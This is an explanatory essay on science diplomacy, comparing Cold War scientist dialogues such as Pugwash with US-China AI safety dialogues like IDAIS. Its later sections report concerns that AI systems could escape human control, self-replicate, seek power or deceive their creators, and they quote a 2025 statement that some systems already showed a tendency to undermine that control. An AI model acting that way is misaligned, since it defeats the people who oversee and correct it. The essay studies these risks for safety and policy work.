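# Science diplomacy and international cooperation on AI safety

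## What science diplomacy means and why it might work

Science diplomacy is the use of scientific advice, scientific cooperation and contact between scientists in relations between states. The practice is old. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, created the post of Foreign Secretary in 1723, nearly sixty years before the British government had one. Science diplomacy is hardest between rivals, where the question is whether contact between scientists can help two hostile states manage a danger that neither can manage alone. This question arose with nuclear weapons in the twentieth century and has arisen again with advanced artificial intelligence (AI), above all for the United States and China.

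The scientists involved worry most about loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. A system that escaped control in one country would also threaten others, so neither the American nor the Chinese government can protect its country just by being careful at home. Each also has a reason to wait for the other to act. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for people who organise such meetings, describes a scenario in which American and Chinese developers both skip safety measures because each side expects the other to. If that expectation is wrong, scientists from the two countries might be able to correct it by talking to each other.

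### Three dimensions, then two

Most of the vocabulary goes back to a June 2009 meeting in London, held by the Royal Society and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). The resulting report, the Royal Society's *New frontiers in science diplomacy* (2010), divides the field into three dimensions. "Science in diplomacy" means scientific advice that informs foreign policy and negotiations. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews existing research so that governments can negotiate from a common account. "Diplomacy for science" means using diplomacy to make international research possible, as with ITER, an experimental fusion reactor too expensive for any one country. "Science for diplomacy" means using scientific cooperation to improve relations between states. European governments founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory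 near Geneva, partly for this purpose after the Second World War, and German and Israeli scientists had some of their first post-war contacts there.

A single project can fit more than one category. SESAME, a laboratory in Jordan, is a synchrotron, a ring-shaped accelerator whose circling electrons give off intense light that researchers use to examine materials and biological molecules. In 2010, with the machine still under construction, its partners were Bahrain, Cyprus, Egypt, Israel, Iran, Jordan, Pakistan, the Palestinian Authority and Turkey. The Middle East had no synchrotron, and the partners could get one only by pooling their resources, which took agreement between governments and so counts as diplomacy for science. But SESAME was also meant to build ties across the region, and it brought scientists from states that do not recognise each other into the same training sessions, which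 is science for diplomacy. The Royal Society and AAAS later classed it only as science for diplomacy, and so does S4D4C, a training project on science diplomacy with European Union funding. That label fits what the foreign ministries hoped for, but a biologist who applies for time on the machine probably has other reasons. CERN also falls into both categories, since the 2010 scheme puts its Large Hadron Collider under diplomacy for science and the laboratory itself under science for diplomacy.

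The Royal Society conceded that science diplomacy could do little on its own to bring peace to the Middle East.

By November 2023 the two organisations were asking whether the scheme needed revising. The Royal Society's *Science diplomacy*, a summary of their first roundtable, reports that participants still found the three-part structure useful and wanted only some clarification. The Royal Society's *Science diplomacy in an era of disruption* (2025), also written with AAAS, went further and replaced the three dimensions with two, "science impacting diplomacy" and "diplomacy impacting science". The first covers both scientific advice and cooperation that improves relations. The second covers the help diplomats give to research and the obstacles governments put in its way, such as sanctions, visa restrictions and funding rules that keep researchers from rival countries apart.

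One reason for the change was that people confused the three phrases, which all combined the same two nouns, and many activities fell under more than one of them. The larger reason was that the optimism of 2010 no longer seemed justified. The 2010 text declared that the values of science were the same all over the world, but the 2025 text questions whether the leading scientific nations share them. It also accepts that some security controls on research are justified, whereas the earlier text treated them mostly as barriers to overcome. By 2025, large technology companies had become diplomatic actors in their own right, and CERN had ended its cooperation with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. Science had also become a cause of rivalry. When the United States and China renewed their science and technology agreement, they left out sensitive fields such as AI and semiconductors.

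Some scientists draw the opposite lesson from the same events. In *We cannot let diplomatic conflicts stop scientists from working together* (2026), the physicist Chris Llewellyn Smith defends projects such as CERN and SESAME. He argues that political tension is nothing new and that blocking collaboration does increasing harm.

The 2025 scheme describes the world more frankly but sorts proposals less precisely. It does not remove the overlap either, since using science to strengthen relations falls under both of its headings. The three older terms are more useful for telling one AI proposal from another, as long as one remembers the revision's main warning that states can use science diplomacy as a tool for competition as well as cooperation.

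### Track two and epistemic communities

Much of the contact between scientists from rival states happens in private meetings that do not commit their governments to anything. Diplomats call official talks between governments "track one" and unofficial talks "track two". In *Track II Diplomacy*, Montville recalls coining "track two" in 1980 at the Esalen Institute in California, after the United States had halted cultural and educational exchanges with the Soviet Union over the invasion of Afghanistan. Montville, then an American diplomat, told the private citizens there that his job was track one and theirs was track two.

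The term "track two" first appeared in print in 1981, in an article by Joseph Montville and the psychiatrist William Davidson. They defined it as "unofficial, non-structured interaction" and assumed that appeals to goodwill and reasonableness can ease a conflict. Montville's 2006 essay *Track Two Diplomacy* also gives a more sober definition, which he wrote in 1987. Under that definition, track two helps official leaders by exploring possible solutions out of public view, without formal bargaining, and never replaces track one. It can help because leaders have to look strong and wary in front of an enemy, so they cannot easily suggest a concession or admit a doubt. A professor can do both, and the government loses nothing if the idea fails.

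A much narrower definition of track two diplomacy would run into exceptions. Jones (2015), in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, finds participants who range from people far removed from official life to officials "acting in their private capacity". The United States Institute of Peace reserves the term "track 1.5" for meetings that include such officials. Jones also regrets the word "diplomacy", since the people who do this work represent nobody. Governments have long viewed them with suspicion. The Logan Act, an American law of 1799, makes it a crime for a citizen to negotiate with a foreign government without authority. George Shultz, Secretary of State under Ronald Reagan, recalls in his foreword to Jones's book that he more than once had officials tell a foreign government that Washington had nothing to do with a track two initiative. He came to support the method after he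 left office, which counts in its favor but also suggests that people still in office may be harder to persuade.

Track two describes a kind of meeting. It leaves open why a government should care what the people in the meeting think, and for that the usual theory is that of epistemic communities. The political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defined such a community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to the knowledge that policy there requires. Its members have four things in common:

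1. principled beliefs, the values that give them a reason to act;
2. causal beliefs, about what produces the problem and which policies would lead to which results;
3. notions of validity, the criteria by which they weigh evidence and accept a claim as knowledge;
4. a policy enterprise, a set of practices that they direct at the problem in the belief that people will be better off for it.

These four features together distinguish an epistemic community from other groups. Economists as a whole are a profession because they share methods but not values or a policy aim, though Keynesian economists may form an epistemic community. Members of an interest group share a policy aim but not causal beliefs. Haas adds that if evidence contradicted their causal beliefs, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, whereas an interest group would continue. Members of an epistemic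 community need not be natural scientists, though Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complains that later research studied almost no one else.

Haas argues that specialists gain influence when leaders are uncertain. Leaders facing an unfamiliar technical problem, often after a crisis, cannot tell what their own choices will lead to or how other states' choices will affect them. They may not even know which outcome would serve their country. So they turn to specialists, whose interpretation of the problem helps them work out where their interests lie. When specialists with the same beliefs advise two governments, the governments may come to define their interests in compatible ways. As these specialists take posts in ministries and international secretariats, their views become part of routine and can outlast the conditions that first brought the specialists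 in. The theory offers hope for rival states because it holds that governments can learn new interests from scientists as well as get their help in pursuing existing ones.

Science diplomacy, track two and epistemic communities overlap, but science diplomacy is defined by the content of the contact, track two by the standing of the speakers, and an epistemic community by the beliefs of its experts. A dialogue of former officials and policy experts, such as the one on AI between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing, is track two but hardly science diplomacy. The network of AI safety institutes practises science diplomacy, but it is official rather than track two, because its members are government or government-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Members of an epistemic community may never all meet, because their ideas can spread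 through journals and conferences. There are fewer candidates for all three terms. They include the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from East and West discussed nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which have brought Chinese and Western AI scientists together since 2023.

### Four conditions

No single author in this literature makes the whole case for using scientists as a channel between rivals, so the four conditions below are reconstructed from the theories above and the worries of people who run such dialogues. The channel works if (1) experts from rival states can agree on the danger, (2) they reach decision-makers, (3) policy changes as a result, and (4) the exchange does not help the rival more than it reduces the danger.

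Contact between scientists changes policy only if conditions one to three all hold. If, purely for illustration, each held half the time and independently of the others, contact would change policy one time in eight. A dialogue with no visible result may have failed to meet any of the three, and the remedy depends on which. Condition four concerns the downsides of the exchange, so a dialogue could meet the first three conditions and still be a mistake.

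Scientists tend to take the condition of agreement among experts for granted, but Haas did not. He observed that when the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions, politics settles the issue more than technical merit does. His definition also requires experts to share values as well as facts, which is hard for people from two rival political systems. A partial answer is to agree on terminology before trying to agree on policy. American and Chinese arms control scientists once compiled a joint glossary of nuclear security terms so that negotiators would mean the same thing by the same word, and Guest and colleagues suggest a glossary for AI safety too.

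Participants in science diplomacy can reach agreement with each other more easily than they can gain access to decision-makers. Montville, who supports the method, describes a dilemma in which trust grows between the participants, but the decisions are made by leaders who weren't there. Taking part can also reduce participants' access to those leaders. Guest and colleagues warn that outsiders may see participants as dealing improperly with an adversary, which could harm their careers and credibility at home. Including people with strong government ties doesn't fully solve the problem, since they can presumably carry a message further but may have less freedom in what they say. Guest and colleagues expect this to affect Chinese participants more than American ones.

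Even when scientists' message reaches leaders, they may leave policy unchanged, or they may have asked for advice only to justify a decision they had already made. Realists object that states follow power and security whatever their scientists believe. Haas concedes much of this. He acknowledges that early studies found governments no more willing to give up autonomy over technical matters than over security, and he accepts that the distribution of power limits what experts can achieve. But he argues that power matters less under uncertainty, because leaders cannot simply pursue their interests when they do not know what would serve them. This argument holds only while leaders feel uncertain, and a government convinced that its survival depends on leading in AI has less reason to ask scientists for advice.

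Even a successful dialogue is worthwhile only if its benefits outweigh its harms. Guest and colleagues fear that safety talks could spread knowledge of how to build advanced AI, because people who understand how it fails usually know a good deal about building it too. This might strengthen a rival, put powerful systems within reach of more reckless developers, or speed up the whole field and so leave less time for safety work. Laboratories may also decline to send staff because of this risk. Organisers can reduce it by asking participants not to share technical specifics and by steering the discussion towards concepts. But this works against the first condition, because experts who may not discuss the details of their systems will find it harder to establish that they agree about the danger.

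## What Cold War scientist dialogues achieved

Supporters of scientist dialogues on AI often cite nuclear arms control as evidence that such meetings work. Nathan Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares IDAIS to the Pugwash conferences, which he writes "proved influential" in achieving the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. New America's *To Ensure a Responsible AI Future, We Need Global Cooperation* (2024) names Pugwash as "loose inspiration" for a different set of AI meetings. Guest and colleagues write more cautiously that expert networks "seem to have been helpful" in nuclear arms control.

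Pugwash scientists certainly discussed these subjects before the treaties existed, but so did diplomats, generals and newspapers. A claim of influence needs four things to support it:

1. the scientists had the idea before governments adopted it;
2. they had a path to people who could act on it;
3. officials or archives, and not only the scientists, confirm that it counted;
4. no rival explanation, such as a crisis or a new leader, accounts for the result as well.

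Some historians would rather not apply such a test. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, call Pugwash's influence a "thorny question", because participants avoided writing down sensitive matters and many government files remain secret. They suggest considering other signs of significance, such as how long Pugwash has lasted. But an organisation can last for decades without changing anything, and people who cite Pugwash in support of AI dialogues claim that it influenced treaties.

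### How Pugwash worked

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a manifesto in London calling on scientists to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear war. Albert Einstein was among the signatories. Two years later, twenty-two scientists, four of them from the Soviet Union, met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting. A small Continuing Committee then chose the participants for one or two conferences a year, mostly by word of mouth. Participants read each other's papers in advance, met for three to five days and agreed not to reveal who had said what. The committee set aside small rooms for private talks and arranged picnics and concerts so that people could talk outside the formal sessions.

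The founders often said that scientists shared a common language and could put national loyalties aside. Kraft and Sachse regard this as a useful myth. Participants never put those loyalties aside, but their belief that they could was one reason they came back after bad meetings.

Communist governments chose their participants for political reliability, and briefed and debriefed them. Western scientists could criticise their own governments but often struggled to get them to listen. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista calls this the "paradox of state strength", in which the more centralised state gave its scientists less freedom but better access to top leaders. China used its control to withdraw its scientists after 1960 and sent none again until 1985.

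American officials were suspicious too. Paul Rubinson's chapter in *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy*, edited by Kraft and Sachse (2020), recounts how President Eisenhower's science adviser told a Pugwash organiser in 1960 that he doubted the value of the conferences. The following year, a Senate subcommittee portrayed the American participants as dupes. Their access improved when John F. Kennedy became president, because his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had attended Pugwash meetings.

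### Black boxes and the test ban

In 1958, the nuclear powers began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Underground tests were the hardest to police because seismometers detect both explosions and earthquakes, and at long range the scientists of the time could not always tell the two apart. The United States therefore wanted to inspect suspicious sites, but the Soviet Union regarded inspectors as spies. According to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union offered three inspections in August 1960, compared with the 20 the United States suggested, then withdrew the offer in November 1961.

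At the Pugwash conference of September 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed that governments place sealed, unmanned seismic stations, soon known as "black boxes", in areas prone to earthquakes. An international authority would check the boxes periodically and analyse their records. Instruments closer to each event would leave fewer tremors unexplained, so fewer would require a visit by foreigners.

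The proposal quickly reached heads of government, and few unofficial conferences have left such a clear record of doing this. Khrushchev raised it in a letter to Kennedy, who replied in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev* that the conference had produced "some interesting suggestions". In Parliament in November, the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, credited the six scientists (Hansard, 1962). According to a note published with one of Kennedy's letters, Khrushchev agreed in January 1963 to move two of the proposed stations to suit the president. The US State Department's *Editorial Note* lists ten meetings between American and Soviet negotiators that month with the stations on the agenda.

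A newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists noted at the time that the United States had already suggested unmanned stations to supplement staffed posts and inspections. The Pugwash scientists' proposal was more detailed and, probably more important, had Soviet co-authors.

The black boxes also failed to break the deadlock. Kennedy's scientists thought the two or three stations Khrushchev had in mind were far too few. The British government said unmanned stations could not identify every tremor, so some inspections would still be needed. In the January talks the Americans asked for eight to ten inspections a year, while the Soviet side offered three, the same number as in 1960. An informal conversation may have made matters worse. In October a Soviet deputy foreign minister asked the American negotiator Arthur Dean whether two or three inspections would do, according to Dean's recollections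 in the US State Department's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*. Khrushchev concluded that the Americans would accept about that number.

The black-box proposal, the best documented from Pugwash, had little to do with the treaty of August 1963 that its supporters cite. The treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but left underground tests legal, so it needed neither black boxes nor inspections. Kennedy and Khrushchev had also been discussing a partial ban before the boxes could have had much effect. Notes to the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962* quote a letter in which Khrushchev welcomed Kennedy's apparent agreement to one, with a moratorium on underground tests. The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, public fear of radioactive fallout and the editor Norman Cousins, who carried messages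 between the two leaders, help explain why a treaty followed.

Wiesner offers a better case for influence. After a Pugwash meeting in Moscow in 1960, he told the State Department that the Soviets were willing to work with Kennedy on a test ban, and in 1987 he wrote that his Pugwash contacts had been "very important to me" in seeking one. His recollection is weaker evidence than a document from 1963 would be, because he was a Pugwash participant as well as an official and was writing more than two decades later. The contacts also drew criticism during the Senate hearings on the treaty, when conservatives accused Soviet scientists of having lied to Wiesner in Moscow while their government planned new tests.

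There is less public evidence that the conferences influenced the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Kraft and Sachse cite the historian Kai-Henrik Barth, who credits the conferences with ideas that shaped policy around the treaty, but the detailed treaty studies they single out are about the test ban and the ABM Treaty.

### Missile defence

In the 1960s both superpowers were working on missiles that could shoot down other missiles. Many people, including Soviet leaders, thought these defences were obviously good because they protected cities and attacked nobody. Some American scientists disagreed, because an attacker could defeat the interceptors with decoys or extra warheads, usually for less than the defences cost. They also expected a country to build more missiles if it feared that its existing ones might no longer get through.

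According to an article in *Physics Today* by the physicist Frank von Hippel, American scientists put this argument to Soviet colleagues in 1964 and proposed a treaty to limit missile defences. Their listeners included Lev Artsimovich, who headed the Soviet fusion programme. The discussions took place at Pugwash conferences and in a smaller Soviet-American study group that grew out of them. At a summit in 1967, President Johnson and his defence secretary urged limits on missile defence, but Prime Minister Aleksei Kosygin rejected the idea. Five years later the two countries signed the ABM Treaty, which limited each country to two defended sites with 100 interceptors per site.

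The scientists' idea preceded Soviet policy by several years, and they had a path to Moscow through some of its most senior academicians. The evidence that they influenced the policy is weaker. Von Hippel (2013) describes a letter that a committee of Soviet scientists sent to the Federation of American Scientists, which he chaired, after President Reagan announced his own missile defence programme in 1983. In it, the committee wrote that American physicists had played key roles in persuading senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s. But the committee wanted American help against Reagan's programme, so it had good reason to credit them generously. Matthew Evangelista looked for better evidence in Soviet archives but found less than one might hope, according to notes of an interview (Russian Peace and Democracy, *Matthew Evangelista*, 1994).

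Soviet leaders might also have changed their minds for other reasons. Soviet engineers were having trouble with their own missile defence system, and the US Senate approved an American one in 1969 by a single vote, which gave the Soviet Union a system to try to limit through negotiation. These pressures explain the timing of the treaty better than the scientists' influence does, but they are a weaker explanation for why Soviet experts came to describe defence as a cause of the arms race. The American argument probably helped persuade them.

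In 1992, the political scientist Emanuel Adler argued that American strategists and scientists first developed the theory of arms control at home, and that it then spread to the Soviet Union. In his account, the Pugwash conferences acted as a "switchboard" connecting the people involved, and they passed on an idea that already had powerful supporters in Washington.

Adler treats arms control as the work of an epistemic community, but Evangelista denies that Pugwash was one. Physicists of equal standing, such as Hans Bethe and Edward Teller, who had both worked on the first atomic bomb, took opposite sides on the test ban and missile defence. If scientists nevertheless had some influence on the ABM Treaty, experts can influence policy without all agreeing. It may be enough for the ones leaders trust to agree.

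### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

The Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, arguing among other things that it could not verify a ban. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near the main test site in each country. By July American seismologists were recording in Kazakhstan, within about 200 kilometres of the Soviet site. At that distance instruments pick up weak, high-frequency waves that fade before they reach stations abroad, so the team could measure how small an explosion a monitoring network could detect.

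The idea of monitoring stations inside the Soviet Union went back to the 1950s, but now a private group had put American instruments close to one of the country's most secret places. The group had excellent access to the Soviet leadership through the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, vice-president of the Academy and an adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev. Velikhov had also founded the committee of Soviet scientists that wrote to von Hippel's federation. According to Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*, the committee's studies advised Moscow to answer Reagan's missile defence programme with cheap countermeasures instead of building its own.

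The stations did not persuade Reagan to stop testing. The Soviet Union resumed its own tests in February 1987 and had the Americans switch off their instruments during them. But the project showed that Moscow would accept foreign monitoring, which American officials had long doubted. In 1988 the two governments measured explosions at each other's test sites in an official Joint Verification Experiment. In 1990 they ratified a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests, with new rules for checking compliance.

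Gorbachev might have opened the test sites anyway. He wanted to show that his country had changed, and in September 1986 his government also accepted inspections of military exercises in Europe. The NRDC project gave him a quick way to act on this aim without waiting for Washington, though it probably wasn't the source of the aim. It also gave both governments practical experience of monitoring before they had to agree on it.

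### Persuasion and state control

Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) argues that scientists, doctors and other activists who worked across the Cold War divide changed Soviet policy on nuclear testing and missile defence. Many observers consider their influence negligible. Kraft and Sachse's edited volume gives the sceptics some support, because it shows that governments watched the conferences closely and tried to use them.

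Fabian Lüscher's chapter finds that Soviet participants were loyal both to the party and to their foreign colleagues. In their reports to Moscow, they stressed the points on which Pugwash agreed with official policy and used the party's language. They could still have had influence, since they were reporting to the Central Committee. But their dual loyalty made it hard for Americans to know whether a Soviet colleague who changed his position had been persuaded or had received new instructions.

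Western governments also tried to steer the Pugwash conferences. The State Department discreetly briefed American participants, and in 1963 the British Foreign Office asked whether Washington planned to plant official views at the next meeting. After a 1964 conference in Czechoslovakia criticised a proposed NATO nuclear force, a senior American diplomat complained that it had endorsed Soviet policy. President Johnson declined to send greetings to the conferences as Kennedy had done, partly for fear of anti-communists in Congress. American Pugwash was run by much the same scientists under both presidents, and they lost influence mainly because the White House had stopped listening to them.

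State control therefore limits Evangelista's argument more than it refutes it. In his commentary on the volume, he complains that many chapters contain little about whether Pugwash affected war and peace. The historians have explained how governments managed the scientists, but this does not show whether the scientists ever changed a government's position.

### Other channels

Like Pugwash, the Dartmouth Conferences, which began in 1960, brought together prominent Americans and Soviets, but many of them were not scientists. The conferences shared some members with Pugwash but could discuss political disputes that physics did not help to settle, and they came to focus on regional conflicts such as the one in the Middle East.

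In 1980 the US National Academy of Sciences set up the Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC), which held regular private talks with a Soviet counterpart. CISAC's members included Richard Garwin and Wolfgang Panofsky, physicists who had advised American presidents, so it had better access in Washington than most Pugwash groups. It later opened talks with Chinese scientists, which produced the joint nuclear glossary mentioned earlier.

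The American and Soviet academies had also exchanged researchers since 1959 under formal agreements. Most of those visits had nothing to do with weapons, but through them scientists on the two sides already knew each other when arms control came up. The exchanges were vulnerable to politics. In 1980 the American academy suspended joint symposia to protest the internal exile of the physicist Andrei Sakharov.

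### Cooperation between weapons laboratories

American and Soviet bomb designers met through the Joint Verification Experiment, and the collapse of the Soviet Union in December 1991 gave them a reason to work together. In February 1992 the directors of Russia's two main weapons laboratories visited Los Alamos and Livermore, and their American counterparts went to Russia the same month. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos at the time, later gathered both sides' recollections in *Doomed to Cooperate* (2016).

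The laboratories started with basic science, including experiments that used explosives to create extremely strong magnetic fields, a Russian speciality. From 1994 they also worked on protecting plutonium and highly enriched uranium. They installed fences, cameras and radiation detectors at Russian sites and helped set up reliable inventories, so that staff would notice if material went missing. This work soon became part of a larger government programme. In 2001 auditors for the US Congress reported that American-funded systems, some only partly complete, protected about 190 of the roughly 600 tonnes of weapons-usable material that Russia held outside its warheads.

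Washington accepted the risks of this cooperation because it worried that thieves would sell bomb material and that unpaid Russian scientists would go to work for countries seeking a bomb. Moscow accepted them because it needed money and equipment to keep its laboratories going. Neither side had much to gain from stealing the other's warhead designs, since both had decades of experience and thousands of weapons. The cooperation shrank as relations worsened, and Russia ended most of the joint security work in 2014, the year it annexed Crimea.

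A similar exchange with China was much shorter. In the mid-1990s the American laboratories began working with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. They discussed export controls and ways of verifying a test ban, and in 1998 they demonstrated in Beijing a system for protecting nuclear material. In May 1999 a House of Representatives committee led by Christopher Cox published a report alleging that China had stolen design information on seven American warheads. The exchange ended amid the scandal.

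Panofsky and other scholars at Stanford University criticised the Cox report for errors and unsupported conclusions, and the suspected leak behind the scandal dated from the 1980s, before the exchange began. Still, worry about espionage was more reasonable with China than with Russia, because China had carried out far fewer nuclear tests than the United States and had more to learn from American designs. The American government also faced no emergency in China, as it had in Russia, that could outweigh this risk. An exchange can therefore end because politicians believe it fails the fourth condition, even if no one has shown that it leaked a secret.

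### When scientists had influence

Scientists had the most effect when leaders already wanted to solve a problem but lacked the technical means. Gorbachev wanted to prove that a test ban was verifiable, and the NRDC brought seismometers. Kennedy and Khrushchev also wanted a test ban, but better instruments could not settle their dispute over inspections because it was partly about mutual trust.

Personal access to leaders also mattered more than a conference's size or fame. Wiesner and Velikhov could speak to theirs directly, and Pugwash lost much of its influence in Washington once the president no longer wanted to hear from it. Such access is hard to arrange in advance, since nobody in 1958 knew that Wiesner would be in the White House three years later.

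Scientists needed a subject they could discuss without revealing much sensitive information. Seismic records can show that a bomb went off without showing how to build it, and better locks on a plutonium store do not improve anyone's warheads. Even on such subjects, persuasion was slow. American scientists proposed a treaty on missile defence in 1964, but none was signed until 1972.

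## Dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists and policy experts on AI

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the AI meetings that most resemble the early Pugwash conferences. Four computer scientists convened the first one in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum, which takes no money from companies that develop AI, now runs the meetings. One of its founders, Fynn Heide, co-wrote the guide by Guest and colleagues.

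Each IDAIS meeting lasts a few days and produces a public statement in English and Chinese. In Venice in 2024, the scientists spent a day discussing risks and remedies, wrote a statement based on the discussion, and presented it the next day to a group that included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. At the London meeting in 2026, they drafted and signed the text within three days, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The signed texts make IDAIS easier to follow than Pugwash, whose participants avoided writing down sensitive matters. But they are weaker evidence of agreement among experts than they look, because people who think the danger is exaggerated have little reason to attend, and a text that everyone present can sign within three days probably leaves the hardest questions open.

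### What the five statements ask for

The Oxford signatories wrote mainly about regulation within each country. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), from the research centre that Russell founded, lists their demands. They wanted governments to register every model above a certain capability level, monitor large data centres and require independent audits. They also wanted "red lines", limits that no AI system may cross, and procedures for shutting down every copy of a system that crossed one. They said leading developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

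Participants in the next meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, proposed the red lines that the Oxford statement had not listed. Under their proposal, nobody should develop systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. They also made the comparison with the Cold War, writing that cooperation between scientists and governments had "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe".

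Six months later in Venice, the scientists turned to enforcement, in recommendations that Gardels reprints in full. An international body would bring together national AI safety authorities and ensure that states adopted a minimum set of precautions. Experts would set up incident reporting and contingency plans. Countries could eventually refuse market access to developers who did not comply. Developers would watch for early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model might be close to a red line. Above a threshold, they would have to submit a "safety case", a structured argument that the system is very unlikely to cause harm. The Venice text comes closest to arms control because the scientists also called for research into ways for one state to check another's claims without learning its secrets. The seismometers in Kazakhstan served a similar purpose for nuclear tests.

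The Shanghai statement of July 2025 repeated many of these demands but described the danger as already present. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter on AI safety in China, points out that earlier statements had placed the risks largely in the future. The Shanghai signatories wrote that some existing systems had shown both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' control. Concordia AI is a sympathetic observer, since its chief executive signed the statement.

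The London meeting, in April 2026, dealt more narrowly with AI-driven attacks. The full text of its statement appears in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories predicted that criminals, terrorists and even lone individuals would gain some state-level means of cyberattack within a year, and that biological misuse would follow. They asked governments and developers to agree, in a legal compact, on the levels of hacking ability at which a model would have to be tested before release and, where necessary, delayed. Defenders would get access to the most capable models first, so that they could repair weaknesses before attackers found them. Companies that make DNA to order would have to screen customers' orders. The signatories mentioned loss of control only as a further risk, for which cyberattacks should serve as a warning.

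The London text omits the one-third spending target and the international body proposed in Venice. It calls on each leading country to build its own capacity to test models, and says the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate. This programme is more modest, but rival governments may find it easier to accept. A terrorist with an AI system that can hack a power grid threatens both countries, and they can cooperate against that threat without admitting that their own developers might lose control of their systems.

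### How governments and laboratories responded

After the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, and the organisers reported that the officials reacted enthusiastically. The Shanghai participants met officials too. Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award and Nobel Prize winner, also met Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo, the party's 24-member leadership. Hinton later met a vice minister of science and technology. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised the risk of losing control of AI, but the official summaries do not specify which risks he and the officials discussed.

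The organisers' accounts of the first four dialogues name no serving American official. Two of the best-known Western participants, Bengio and Hinton, work in Canada. IDAIS therefore seems to have had better access to the Chinese government than to the American one, even though most of its Western members are free to speak openly with anyone in Washington.

The chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, signed the Beijing statement, and a researcher at the American developer Anthropic signed the Venice statement. Their signatures do not commit their employers. The clearest sign that an organization has taken up the statements' ideas comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a large research institute whose staff had signed the Venice statement. In July 2025 it published a risk framework, written with Concordia AI, that sets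 red lines and early-warning indicators for cyberattacks, self-replication and deception, and it tested 18 models against them. These terms closely match those in the Beijing and Venice statements. But the laboratory could have taken the idea from Western companies, which already had similar frameworks that the Venice signatories said they were building on.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University has run since 2019 and relies more on former officials and foreign policy scholars. The thirteenth round took place in Dubai in November 2025, according to Tsinghua CISS (2025), the university's centre for international security. More than thirty people attended, including Colin Kahl, a former senior official in the US defence department. They worked on a scheme for sorting AI risks into tiers and compared what each side means by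 "loss of control". They also acted out one scenario about non-state groups that threaten national security and another about AI systems that behave inconsistently.

Such exercises can show whether the two sides would interpret an event the same way. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that hosts the talks, has warned that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. A shared vocabulary would help in that situation, but it is a small result for six years of meetings. Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, drawing on seven years of track two talks, argue in Brookings' *From Geneva* that the two countries should keep talking while they compete.

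In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on AI and security was five years old by then, but Tsinghua CISS does not claim that it led to the agreement. In the CISS account, the Dubai participants built on what the presidents had agreed. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* traces the agreement to official talks that the two governments had held that May. Participants in the dialogue may have suggested the idea to their governments earlier, but showing this would require a dated proposal and an official who remembered reading it.

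### Chinese scientists and the state

Several Chinese scholars who sign IDAIS statements also lead the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. Its leading figures include Yao, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet. The association launched in February 2025 at an AI summit in Paris. It mainly represents China abroad. Unlike the British and American institutes, it does not test models itself, although some of its members do.

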